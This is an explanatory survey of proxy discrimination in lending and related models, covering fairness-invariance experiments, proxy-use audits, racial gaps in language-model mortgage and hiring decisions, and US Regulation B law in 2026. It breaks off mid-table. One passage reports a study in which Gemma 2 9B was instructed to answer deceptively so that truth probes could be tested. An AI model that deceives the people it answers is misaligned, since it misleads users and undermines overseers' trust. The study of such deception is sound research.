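Parikh and colleagues enforced each kind of invariance on five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks. In the four comparisons below, the groups are women and men. To widen the difference in outcomes, the researchers removed half of the women who had the outcome. In the original Adult data, a standard set of US census records, 11% of women and 30% of men had high incomes. In the original Taiwanese credit data, 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted. The table gives the rates after the removal.

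| Prediction | Women / men with the outcome | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary model | With marginal invariance | With class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 6% / 31% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Default next month (Taiwan) | 12% / 25% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fluid in the lungs (X-ray) | 20.5% / 30.9% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | 8.5% / 16.0% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

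The equalized-odds gap measures how far the two groups' detection and false-alarm rates differ, so zero is ideal. Marginal invariance reduced the difference between the groups in the share flagged to 0.04 or less in all four cases, as guaranteed. But it widened the equalized-odds gap on Adult and Taiwan and made the predictions much less accurate, with AUC falling from 0.89 to 0.79 on Adult and from 0.75 to 0.68 on Taiwan.

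On the X-rays, removing information about sex narrowed the gap in error rates and lowered AUC by only about 0.01. The removal was incomplete, since probes could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.98 before. At a medium setting, marginal invariance narrowed the gap for fluid in the lungs from 0.10 to 0.02, but at the strongest setting the gap was 0.05. The gap for enlarged hearts also narrowed and then widened. Some of what the ordinary model encoded about sex was therefore unnecessary for diagnosis, and removing it helped, but removing more made the error rates less equal again.

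Two datasets involved race. On COMPAS, which records whether defendants reoffended, marginal invariance narrowed the equalized-odds gap between Black and White defendants from 0.15 to 0.11. On a dataset of violent crime in US communities, grouped by the share of residents who are Black, it widened the gap between groups from 0.20 to 0.28, but this estimate is rough because there were only 400 test cases.

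The Adult result depends on the threshold. The figures in the table use a threshold chosen to balance detections against false alarms. With a threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance *narrowed* the Adult gap, from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model then predicted a high income for almost no one. The advantage of class-conditional invariance is also less certain than the averages in the main results suggest. The paper's list of individual training runs shows gaps for this method of 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult and 0.07 to 0.08 on Taiwan, far above those averages, and the paper does not explain the difference. For the ordinary model and marginal invariance, the list and the main results agree.

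These experiments also suggest another reading of Yang and colleagues' results. When Parikh and colleagues tried the same kind of adversarial training on CheXpert, probes could still predict sex from the representation with an AUC of about 0.95. They suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from removing demographic information because the methods had removed only some of it. The two sides partly agree, since Parikh and colleagues accept that shortcuts are a real risk when a model encodes more about a group than its task requires, and say that all of their ordinary models did. They advise reducing encoding to the lowest level that accurate and fair prediction needs, which may be well above zero.

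### The same model in another population

That lowest level varies between populations. A model's representation might contain only the result of a perfect test for disease. In a hospital where the two racial groups are the same size and 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 are ill, a patient who tests positive has a 75% chance of belonging to group 1. The representation contains 0.047 bits of information about race, and a probe can predict race from it with an AUC of 0.60. At a second hospital, where 20% of each group are ill, the same model's representation contains 0 bits about race, and the AUC is 0.50.

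An auditor would correctly find that race is encoded at the first hospital but not at the second. Class-conditional invariance avoids this problem. If ill patients have the same distribution of representations in both groups, and healthy patients do too, this remains true when the disease becomes more common in one group. Parikh and colleagues confirmed the difference by training models on data where the outcome was equally common in both groups and testing them on data where it was not. With marginal invariance, the difference between groups in the share flagged grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, moving from 0.05 to 0.03.

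Sutariya and Petersen's experiments show the same dependence in practice. They trained a disease model on frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with one image per patient, and tested it on a set in which racial groups had similar numbers of each disease. A probe could read race with an AUC of only 0.64. Balancing the diseases doesn't fully explain this low AUC, since it was 0.62 on unbalanced images from CheXpert. They then cropped each image to a box around the lungs. On CheXpert, this lowered the AUC for race to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis, but on MIMIC-CXR it didn't change the AUC for race, so an auditor's conclusion about whether cropping removes race would depend on which dataset they used.

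The same would happen at the lender if its model's representation held only an accurate estimate of who will repay. If the auditor tests it in a year when two racial groups default equally often, she may find no trace of race. If a factory that employs mostly one group then closes and more of that group default, the same probe can start to detect race in the same model.

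## Lending programs that compute a proxy for race

Nobody could follow the X-ray network's calculation step by step, so the researchers had to infer from error rates and edited representations whether the disease model used race. But an auditor can read a simple lending program line by line. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines "proxy use" for such programs. A program has proxy use of race if one of its intermediate results stands in for race and affects its decision.

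### Four banks

Datta and colleagues introduce the definition with four banks that decide on home loans. To add numbers to their examples, suppose a city has four postcodes with the same number of applicants in each. Applicants are 90% White in w1 and w2 and 90% Black in b1 and b2. Within each racial group in each postcode, half of the applicants are keen to borrow and half show little interest.

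- The race-field bank approves an applicant if the race field is "White".
- The postcode bank has no race field and approves everyone in w1 and w2.
- The suburb bank approves everyone in w1 and b1, because both are suburbs.
- The masking bank approves keen applicants in w1 and w2, and uninterested applicants in b1 and b2.

An auditor can catch the race-field bank without seeing its program, by changing the race on an application and resubmitting it. The auditor can catch the postcode bank from its approval rates, which are 90% for White applicants and 10% for Black applicants. But the suburb bank and the masking bank each approve exactly half of each group. The masking bank does this by approving 90% of keen White applicants and 10% of keen Black applicants, then offering loans to Black applicants who are unlikely to take them.

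These two banks read the same postcode field and compute different things from it. The masking bank checks whether the postcode is w1 or w2, which is a good proxy for race. The suburb bank checks whether it is w1 or b1, which is unrelated to race.

### Association and influence

In the strictest version of the definition, an intermediate result is a proxy for race only if each determines the other. The program uses the proxy if changing that result, with the other inputs fixed, can change the decision.

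To count as a proxy for race, a quantity must both predict race and be predictable from it. In a completely segregated city, the postcode would determine race, but race would only narrow the postcode down to two possibilities. If one-way prediction were enough, the suburb bank would be using a proxy, and so would almost any model with many inputs, because the inputs together usually predict race.

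Real proxies are imperfect, so Datta and colleagues replace both conditions with measurements. Write U for the intermediate result and S for race. The association between them is

d(U,S) = 1 − [H(U|S) + H(S|U)] / H(U,S),

where H(U,S) is the uncertainty about the two together. This equals the mutual information divided by H(U,S), so it is 0 if U and S are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The influence of U is the probability that the decision changes when U takes the value computed for another randomly chosen applicant and everything else stays the same. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate result has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

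In the masking bank, U is the answer to "is the postcode w1 or w2?" It matches race for 90% of applicants, so it carries 0.531 bits of information about race. U and race, S, each have 1 bit of uncertainty, so H(U,S) is 2 − 0.531 = 1.469 bits, and the association is 0.531/1.469 = 0.36. Another applicant chosen at random has the opposite answer half the time, and switching to that answer always reverses the decision, so the influence is 0.5.

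| Bank | Intermediate result | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race-field | Race | 1 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | Is the postcode w1 or w2? | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Suburb | Is the postcode w1 or b1? | 0 | 0.5 |
| Suburb | The postcode itself | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Masking | Is the postcode w1 or w2? | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Masking | The final decision | 0 | 0.5 |

With thresholds of 0.3 for association and 0.1 for influence, the auditor flags the three banks that sort applicants by race and clears the suburb bank. If she lowers the association threshold to 0.2, she flags the suburb bank too, because the postcode it reads is itself an intermediate result. The influence threshold matters just as much. A bank could decide on income but approve the borderline 10% of applicants only if they live in w1 or w2. Its postcode test would have the same association of 0.36 but an influence of only 0.05, so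 the auditor would clear the bank even though it turns away every borderline applicant from b1 and b2.

### Detection and repair

Datta and colleagues' detection algorithm checks every expression in the program, including the program as a whole. It estimates each expression's association and influence from a sample of applicants whose race is recorded, then lists the expressions that exceed both thresholds. A person then judges whether each listed use is acceptable.

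A second algorithm repairs an unacceptable use by replacing an expression in or near the proxy with a constant. It tries several replacements and keeps the one that reduces accuracy the least while bringing the association or the influence down to its threshold. In the masking bank's program, it could replace the postcode test with a constant "yes", so the program would approve keen applicants whatever their postcode.

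Datta and colleagues tried this on the Adult census records, treating a prediction of high income as an approved loan. They deleted gender and trained a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. Their detection method flagged the first test, on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair left that test in place, so a repaired program can still compute the proxy. Instead, the repair replaced a later test on education with a constant, which reduced the influence of the relationship test enough to satisfy the thresholds.

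The method needs the program's code because its results depend on how someone wrote the program. Datta and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable if a definition is to meet four conditions:

- A program that relies on the race field uses race.
- Replacing that field with a calculation that predicts it perfectly from other fields does not end the use.
- Adding a field that the program ignores changes nothing.
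- A program whose inputs are independent of race does not use race.

No definition based only on which inputs lead to which outputs can satisfy all four. Datta and colleagues' definition satisfies versions of them that refer to the program's text.

However, rewriting a program can change the auditor's verdict. Suppose the masking bank's programmer checks for w1 on one line and for w2 on another, with the same consequence. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the program no longer contains the combined test. The highest association in the program falls from 0.36 to 0.22, the figure for the postcode itself. With a threshold of 0.3, the auditor would now clear the bank. Datta and colleagues state that their method assumes a lender who is not trying to evade it.

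### Which proxies, and how many

The theory doesn't set the thresholds, and the values in real data can be very small. Datta and colleagues analysed the promotion exams from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results because too few minority firefighters had qualified. The association between minority status and the output of the promotion rule was 0.044. It was 0.051 for the part of the rule that dealt with lieutenants and 0.060 for the part that dealt with captains. Datta and colleagues argue that this increase from the whole rule to its parts reveals the dispute, even though the values are low. But an ordinary income test that 70% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants pass would score 0.063, so a threshold low enough to flag the exams would also flag the income test.

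A good predictor of repayment can therefore meet the definition. Datta and colleagues removed gender from a set of Japanese credit applications and trained a decision tree whose first test was whether the applicant had a job. Joblessness had an association of 0.020 with gender, while the tree's decision had an association of 0.005. They suggest that a lender could still justify the test, since people without jobs may be less able to repay. An auditor can use their definition to find calculations that need a justification, but Datta and colleagues deliberately left people to judge what counts as one.

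The hardest objection is the number of expressions the algorithm has to check. It treats a + b + c as the same program whatever the order of the terms, so it has to consider every partial sum. A score that adds 30 weighted fields has about a billion partial sums, and a single neural network unit that adds 4,096 numbers has about 10^1,233. With so many candidates, some will match race by chance in any sample. The algorithm can also miss a proxy made up of many expressions that each have little influence but together have a lot. Datta and colleagues implemented it for decision trees, linear models and similar programs, and left deep networks to future work.

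### Changing a person's race

Datta and colleagues intervene on an intermediate result, whereas Su and Zhang define use in terms of interventions on race itself. For the postcode bank, as for the lender with the neighbourhood code, changing an applicant's race but not her address leaves the decision the same. If her address also changes to reflect where each group lives, the approval rate falls from 90% to 10%.

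This broader intervention also fails to detect the masking bank's use of race. The bank approves 50% of applicants whichever race the auditor sets, because the effect on keen applicants cancels the effect on uninterested ones. By Su and Zhang's definition, the bank does not use race unless the auditor examines the two kinds of applicant separately.

Some scholars doubt that anyone can state the intervention properly. The sociologist and legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019) that race is not a trait one can switch while leaving the rest of a person's life unchanged. On her view, a racial category consists partly of social facts, such as where its members could live and how others treat them, so changing "race" while holding those facts fixed leaves out much of what the word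 refers to. In 2020 she and the philosopher Lily Hu extended the argument to the causal diagrams used in machine learning, which show race or sex as a cause of a person's other features. If some of those features partly make up the category, they are not separate effects of it, and nobody can change one while holding the other fixed.

An auditor can avoid part of this problem by changing something narrower and well defined, such as the name on an application or the answer to a postcode test. She then learns how the program responds to that change. Whether the response amounts to treating people differently by race still depends on what the name or postcode means in that society, which is close to Kohler-Hausmann's argument.

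### Mortgage decisions by language models

Most experiments on language models take the narrower approach. In April 2024, Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining two stated races with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In other experiments, they replaced the race field with a distinctively Black or White name, or with the city in the applicant's state that had the highest or lowest share of Black residents. They first reported this work in 2024 in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. The figures below come from the 2025 version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*.

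| Signal of race | Approval gap against Black applicants | Extra interest |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Stated race, with an instruction to "use no bias" | none detected | 0.14 points |
| Name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City | not significant | 0.06 points |

Labeling an applicant "Black" reduced the chance of approval as much as lowering a White applicant's credit score by about 120 points. The approval gap was wider for riskier loans. All eight models that Bowen and colleagues tested also recommended higher interest rates for applicants described as Black. The researchers matched a sample of approved loans to repayment records and found no significant difference in delinquency between Black and White borrowers, so the extra interest did not reflect worse repayment in those data.

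Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average gap, as they do at the masking bank. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tests several models on simulated mortgage applicants. It therefore reports how often a model's recommended rate differs by race at all, as well as the average gap.

Newer models can pass both checks. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

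The names still affected the model's hidden states. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two names in each pair. This average difference grew until the second-to-last layer and almost vanished in the last. They then took 32 approved applications with White names and pushed their hidden states towards those for Black names by adding a multiple of the difference. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned almost every approval into a denial. Pushing applications with Black names in the opposite direction had little effect, whether Gemma had approved or denied them. In another model, Qwen2.5 14B, approvals for Black names were the easiest to overturn.

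Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model suppresses information about race that remains relevant to its decisions. They show that adding a large multiple of the average difference between hidden states for names associated with different races can alter the decision. But that difference is only about 1% of the size of a hidden state, so adding 40 times the difference is a change of about 40%, far larger than a name produces. Swapping the names makes the same change at its natural size, and it altered 22 of 1,500 decisions. As a control, they built difference vectors from pairs of names within one racial group, and these had much less effect. But those vectors were also much shorter, so their weaker effect may be due to their length rather than their direction.

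### Editing race and gender in hiring models

In hiring, the direction of the racial gap has changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, chose candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. But Bowen and colleagues found that models from 2023 and 2024 favoured White applicants in mortgage decisions, so a model's age alone does not predict which group it favours.

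Gao and colleagues' counts also show that an average gap can hide many differences within pairs. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.0 points, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that language models told not to discriminate showed little bias in hiring decisions when the prompts were short. When the prompts also included a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, with Black candidates favoured over White ones and women over men. Gaps also appeared when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or at a mostly White one, such as Georgetown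 or Emory. The models' stated reasons for their decisions were neutral.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the hidden states of several open models. At each layer, they took these steps:

1. Average the hidden states for texts about one group and for texts about the other, using a separate set of artificial examples.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by how much it usually varies, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u.
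3. Find the two groups' average positions along u, and let b be the midpoint.
4. While the model reads a real application, move every hidden state v to that midpoint, replacing v with v − (v·u − b)u.

If the averages along u are 6 and 2, for example, every state ends up at 4. Setting the position to 0 instead badly damaged some models, probably because that value never normally occurs in them.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. On a general knowledge test, Gemma 2 and Mistral 24B lost less than half a percent, while the Gemma 3 models lost between 1% and 3.7%. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, although the texts used to create it were unrelated to colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and acting on it, though a college's name also signals prestige.

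The edit applies Datta and colleagues' repair to a neural network by replacing the position along u, an intermediate result associated with race, with a constant. Karvonen and Marks don't have to search 10^1,233 partial sums because they compute one candidate direction per layer from labelled examples. They could still miss a proxy that lies in another direction or combines features nonlinearly. Like LEACE, the edit may also remove information about other traits that differ between the groups.

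### Features that drive the probe and features that drive the output

A lender's auditor might hope to find such a direction by checking which parts of a hidden state her race probe weights most heavily. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut on a probe for truth. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They compared 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set.

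They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13% |
| High on the probe's list only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

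Removing 54 features from the top of both lists changed 27% of answers. The features high only on the probe's list had the larger effect on the probe's output. The contrast was weaker, at 12% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Features that affect the probe's output are therefore more likely than random ones to affect the model's answers, but a probe's weights are a poor guide to which ones do. Amnesic probing had already shown the same gap between probe and model for whole properties such as part of speech.

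The study is about truth rather than race, but the auditor has the same problem. If she removes the features her probe relies on most, the probe's accuracy may collapse while the lender's decisions hardly change.

### What an embedding adds

Lenders and insurers increasingly combine structured fields with embeddings of text or images. An embedding of a photograph taken to assess a roof may also reflect the expensive cars in the driveway, and the wording of a claim can reveal the writer's first language. To find out what an embedding contributes, Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, proposes that the insurer predict the protected attribute from the structured fields (X), from the embedding (Z), and from both together.

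Three invented cases show why it needs all three predictions. Each case has two racial groups of equal size and the best possible predictor.

| What X and Z hold | From X | From Z | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is the neighbourhood code and Z is a copy of it | 0.53 bits, 90% correct | 0.53 bits, 90% correct | 0.53 bits, 90% correct |
| X is the code and Z is a separate clue, equally accurate and with independent errors | 0.53 bits, 90% correct | 0.53 bits, 90% correct | 0.74 bits, 90% correct |
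| X is field A and Z holds field B, and race depends on whether they differ | 0 bits, 50% correct | 0 bits, 50% correct | 1 bit, 100% correct |

An insurer that tested only the embedding could not distinguish the copy from the separate clue, and would miss the combination of A and B. Comparing accuracy would not reveal the separate clue either. The two clues are right almost 99% of the time when they agree, but the insurer can only guess when they disagree, so overall accuracy stays at 90%. The insurer should therefore compare log loss, which reflects the greater confidence when the clues agree.

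Because real predictors are not the best possible, a gain from adding Z may reflect either new information or easier access to information already in X. An embedding computed only from X cannot add information about race, but it can rearrange X in a way that makes race easier for a simple pricing model to use, as the extra product term did for logistic regression. Blier-Wong makes this point about embeddings of ordinary policy data. Trying a more flexible predictor on X alone helps to distinguish new information from easier access.

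Even a large gain does not show that premiums depend on race. Deleting the whole embedding to see whether premiums change would not show this either, because it would remove information about the condition of the roof as well as the cars in the drive. Blier-Wong asks insurers to transform the embedding to remove the restricted attribute, test what remains together with the structured fields, and trace any change in decisions to the information they meant to remove.

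## Race and its proxies in United States lending law

If an auditor traces a lender's decisions to a stand-in for race, the lender may have broken the law, depending on whether the law restricts the information lenders take in, their reasons for using it, or the results of their decisions. United States lending law used to restrict all three, but in 2026 the federal government stopped policing results under its main statute on credit discrimination.

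That statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, religion, age and other characteristics in 1976. It covers every kind of credit, from mortgages to credit cards and business loans. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011.

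### Asking about race and using it

Regulation B has separate rules for collecting information and for using it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may ask for most things but not for an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders, however, must ask about race so that regulators can monitor them. Many small-business lenders must ask too, although a May 2026 rule reduced what they collect and dropped the more detailed racial categories, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Any lender may ask about race to test its own compliance if it tells applicants they need not answer. A mortgage lender therefore usually has a record of race that it must ignore in its decisions, while a credit card company usually has no record.

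A lender may consider any information it obtains, as long as it doesn't use the information to discriminate. A stricter paragraph in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) bars lenders from considering race "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it. The official commentary allows statistical scoring systems to use age as a variable, under certain conditions, but no other protected characteristic. Together these provisions amount to a ban on race as an input to credit models. They remained in force after the changes of 2026, and they don't mention neighbourhoods, surnames or shopping habits.

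Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, including by intentionally using a neutral-looking stand-in for it. Disparate impact, which Regulation B called the "effects test", requires no intent. *Consumer Laws and Regulations*, an earlier manual for the CFPB's examiners, defines it as a neutral practice that harms a protected group, unless the practice meets a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. For example, the regulation's old commentary said that a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women and minority applicants than others, but would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

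Datta and colleagues' hypothetical banks show that disparate treatment and disparate impact can each occur without the other. The masking bank approves the same share of each group, but it commits disparate treatment because it sorts applicants by postcode in order to lend to fewer Black borrowers. The postcode bank's approval rates are a disparate impact whatever its reasons, but the bank commits disparate treatment only if someone chose the postcodes because of race.

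### The rule of April 2026

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed the effects test from Regulation B, which now states that the Act does not provide for one. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody "designed or applied" it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

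The legal argument is mainly about wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. It relied on a clause that makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which refers to a result rather than a state of mind. The CFPB points out that the credit statute, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, has no such clause. The Federal Reserve had relied on congressional committee reports to read an effects test into it.

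Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. They have a better argument from *Inclusive Communities* itself, where the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers property loans and similar transactions and has no effects language either. The CFPB answers that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without effects liability, but it concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it wrote the section.

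The opponents also make a weaker argument. Under the credit statute, courts must consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, and opponents infer that some violations must be unintentional. The CFPB says that the clause may refer to degrees of intent. A simpler explanation is that the statute also requires lenders to send notices explaining their refusals, and a lender can fail to send one by accident.

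The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two have assumed so without deciding. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether they will accept the reading in the CFPB's rule.

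The CFPB changed its enforcement before it changed the rule. In spring 2026 it told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In its examiners' manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), it now tells examiners to skip the procedures on disparate impact. The focus on direct evidence is narrower than the rule requires, because courts can also infer intent from circumstantial evidence. Lenders had asked the CFPB to declare that statistical gaps alone can never prove disparate treatment, but it declined and left the question to the courts.

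### Intent and learned models

Opponents objected that intent is often hard to prove, and that AI credit models make it harder. A loan officer who dislikes Black applicants may leave evidence by saying so to a colleague or treating two similar files differently. Training keeps whatever reduces a model's error, and the developers may never learn that one of the model's internal quantities tracks race.

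The CFPB replied that neutral policies still break the law if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination. It added that liability for unintended effects could burden AI developers and hold back models that would extend credit to more people, and that in any case Congress had chosen not to impose such liability.

The reply about proxies and pretexts works against a lender that uses a model to disguise a decision it had already made, but it doesn't address the harder case the objection raises, in which a model finds a proxy on its own. So the CFPB's answer depends on its claim about Congress, and therefore on whether it has read the statute correctly.

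### The case against effects liability

Lenders and their trade associations have arguments against effects liability that don't depend on the law's wording. They say a lender already has a reason to drop any criterion that shuts out good customers, because it makes money from borrowers who repay. They also say effects liability makes lenders cautious about new kinds of data, because they can't know in advance how a new criterion will affect each group. Credit unions complained that examiners measured disparate impact inconsistently, and independent mortgage banks said that the CFPB had used it to press them to open branches and lend more to particular groups.

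Their most serious argument is that effects liability encourages lenders to do what the statute forbids. A lender that fears a lawsuit over its approval rates has to compare those rates by race and may adjust its policy to bring them closer together. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court held that New Haven's decision to discard its promotion exam results was itself racial discrimination. The CFPB quotes Justice Scalia's separate opinion in that case, in which he described disparate-impact law as putting a "racial thumb on the scales".

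This argument is much stronger against a lender that lowers its cut-off for one racial group, which treats individuals differently by race, than against one that drops a criterion for everyone after finding that it excludes many Black applicants and predicts almost nothing. In the second case, no applicant's result depends on race. Opponents of the rule also noted that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders balancing their numbers. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) makes the same complaint about the proposal's other supposed harms, and describes cases in which testing for disparate impact led lenders to adopt fairer practices for all their customers.

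Neither side has measured the overall effect on credit. The CFPB expects lenders to save money on testing and litigation but says it lacks the data to estimate how much. It also accepts that some people may lose access to credit or pay more for it, but expects these effects to be limited because lenders still have to obey other laws.

### Housing law, the states and the lawsuits

The most important of those laws is the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The *Inclusive Communities* decision still allows disparate-impact claims under it. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its own regulation on such claims, but the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that this would not remove them from the statute. The center opposes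 the CFPB's rule and represents plaintiffs against it. Because the Fair Housing Act still allows these claims for housing loans, the CFPB's rule matters most for car loans, credit cards, personal loans and business credit.

State laws fill part of that gap. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules that took effect in late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association called them "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" and sued to block them (Lee, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, September 2026). The association argues that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law prohibits (Romero,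 *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026). This is the argument that the CFPB accepted. By 3 September, California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state step up its enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing (Place, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, 2026).

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the federal rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the CFPB did not properly answer the comments, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed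 the second in Massachusetts on 29 October. The first case was still open when the second was filed, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the second as widening an ongoing battle.

### When a proxy counts as the attribute

Now that Regulation B no longer includes the effects test, more depends on when a neutral criterion counts as race. The best-known court decisions on proxies are about jobs, voting and housing rather than credit.

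In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old employee a few weeks before he reached the ten years of service required for a pension. He sued for age discrimination. The Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination, even though pension status and age are correlated. An employer can consider pension status while ignoring age, since a 30-year-old may have ten years of service and a newly hired 60-year-old has none. The employer's reason for using the criterion still matters, however, and the Court left open the case of an employer that assumes people with pensions are old and targets them for that reason.

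*Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) was about a criterion much closer to race. Hawaii let only descendants of people who had lived on the islands in 1778 vote for the trustees of a state agency. The state argued that this was a test of ancestry, not race. The Supreme Court disagreed, writing that "Ancestry can be a proxy for race. It is that proxy here." It relied partly on the law's history, because lawmakers had replaced "races" in an earlier definition with "peoples" and explained that the meaning was the same.

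A federal appeals court put more weight on how closely a proxy tracks a group in *Pacific Shores v. Newport Beach* (2013). The city had restricted group homes in residential areas, and homes for people recovering from addiction argued that they were the real target. The court let their case proceed because they had evidence that the city meant to exclude them. In a footnote, it described proxy discrimination as the use of neutral criteria "so closely associated with the disfavored group" that using them amounts to open discrimination. Its example was a rule against people with grey hair, which would be a rule against older people.

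The CFPB's new commentary is closer to *Hazen Paper*, because it requires both that a criterion function as a proxy and that someone intend it to help or harm a group. Under the *Pacific Shores* footnote, a close enough fit could be sufficient, because a policy that openly sorts people by race is disparate treatment even if nobody bears them ill will. None of these decisions states how close the fit must be, so a neighbourhood code that matches race for 90% of applicants might or might not qualify.

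### Estimating race from a name and an address

Lenders that have no record of race often estimate it to check their own decisions. Most use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health data. It combines census figures on the racial makeup of people with each common surname and on where each group lives. For race r, surname s and neighbourhood g,

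P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r).

Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. Her neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black people in the country and 0.5 in every 10,000 White people. Multiplying the figures for each race gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for White, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 1.2/1.5 = 80%. This assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. The attacker in the warfarin experiment made the same calculation, but with the dosing model instead of census tables.

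Errors in estimates of race distort the racial gaps that lenders measure, and the distortion depends on how the lender discriminates. Suppose a city has two equally large neighbourhoods, one 90% White and the other 90% Black, and race is estimated from neighbourhood alone. One lender approves everyone in the mostly White neighbourhood and nobody in the other. A second lender meets its applicants in person and approves only those who are White.

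| Lender | True gap in approvals | Gap with each applicant placed in the likelier group | Gap with each applicant split between groups by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
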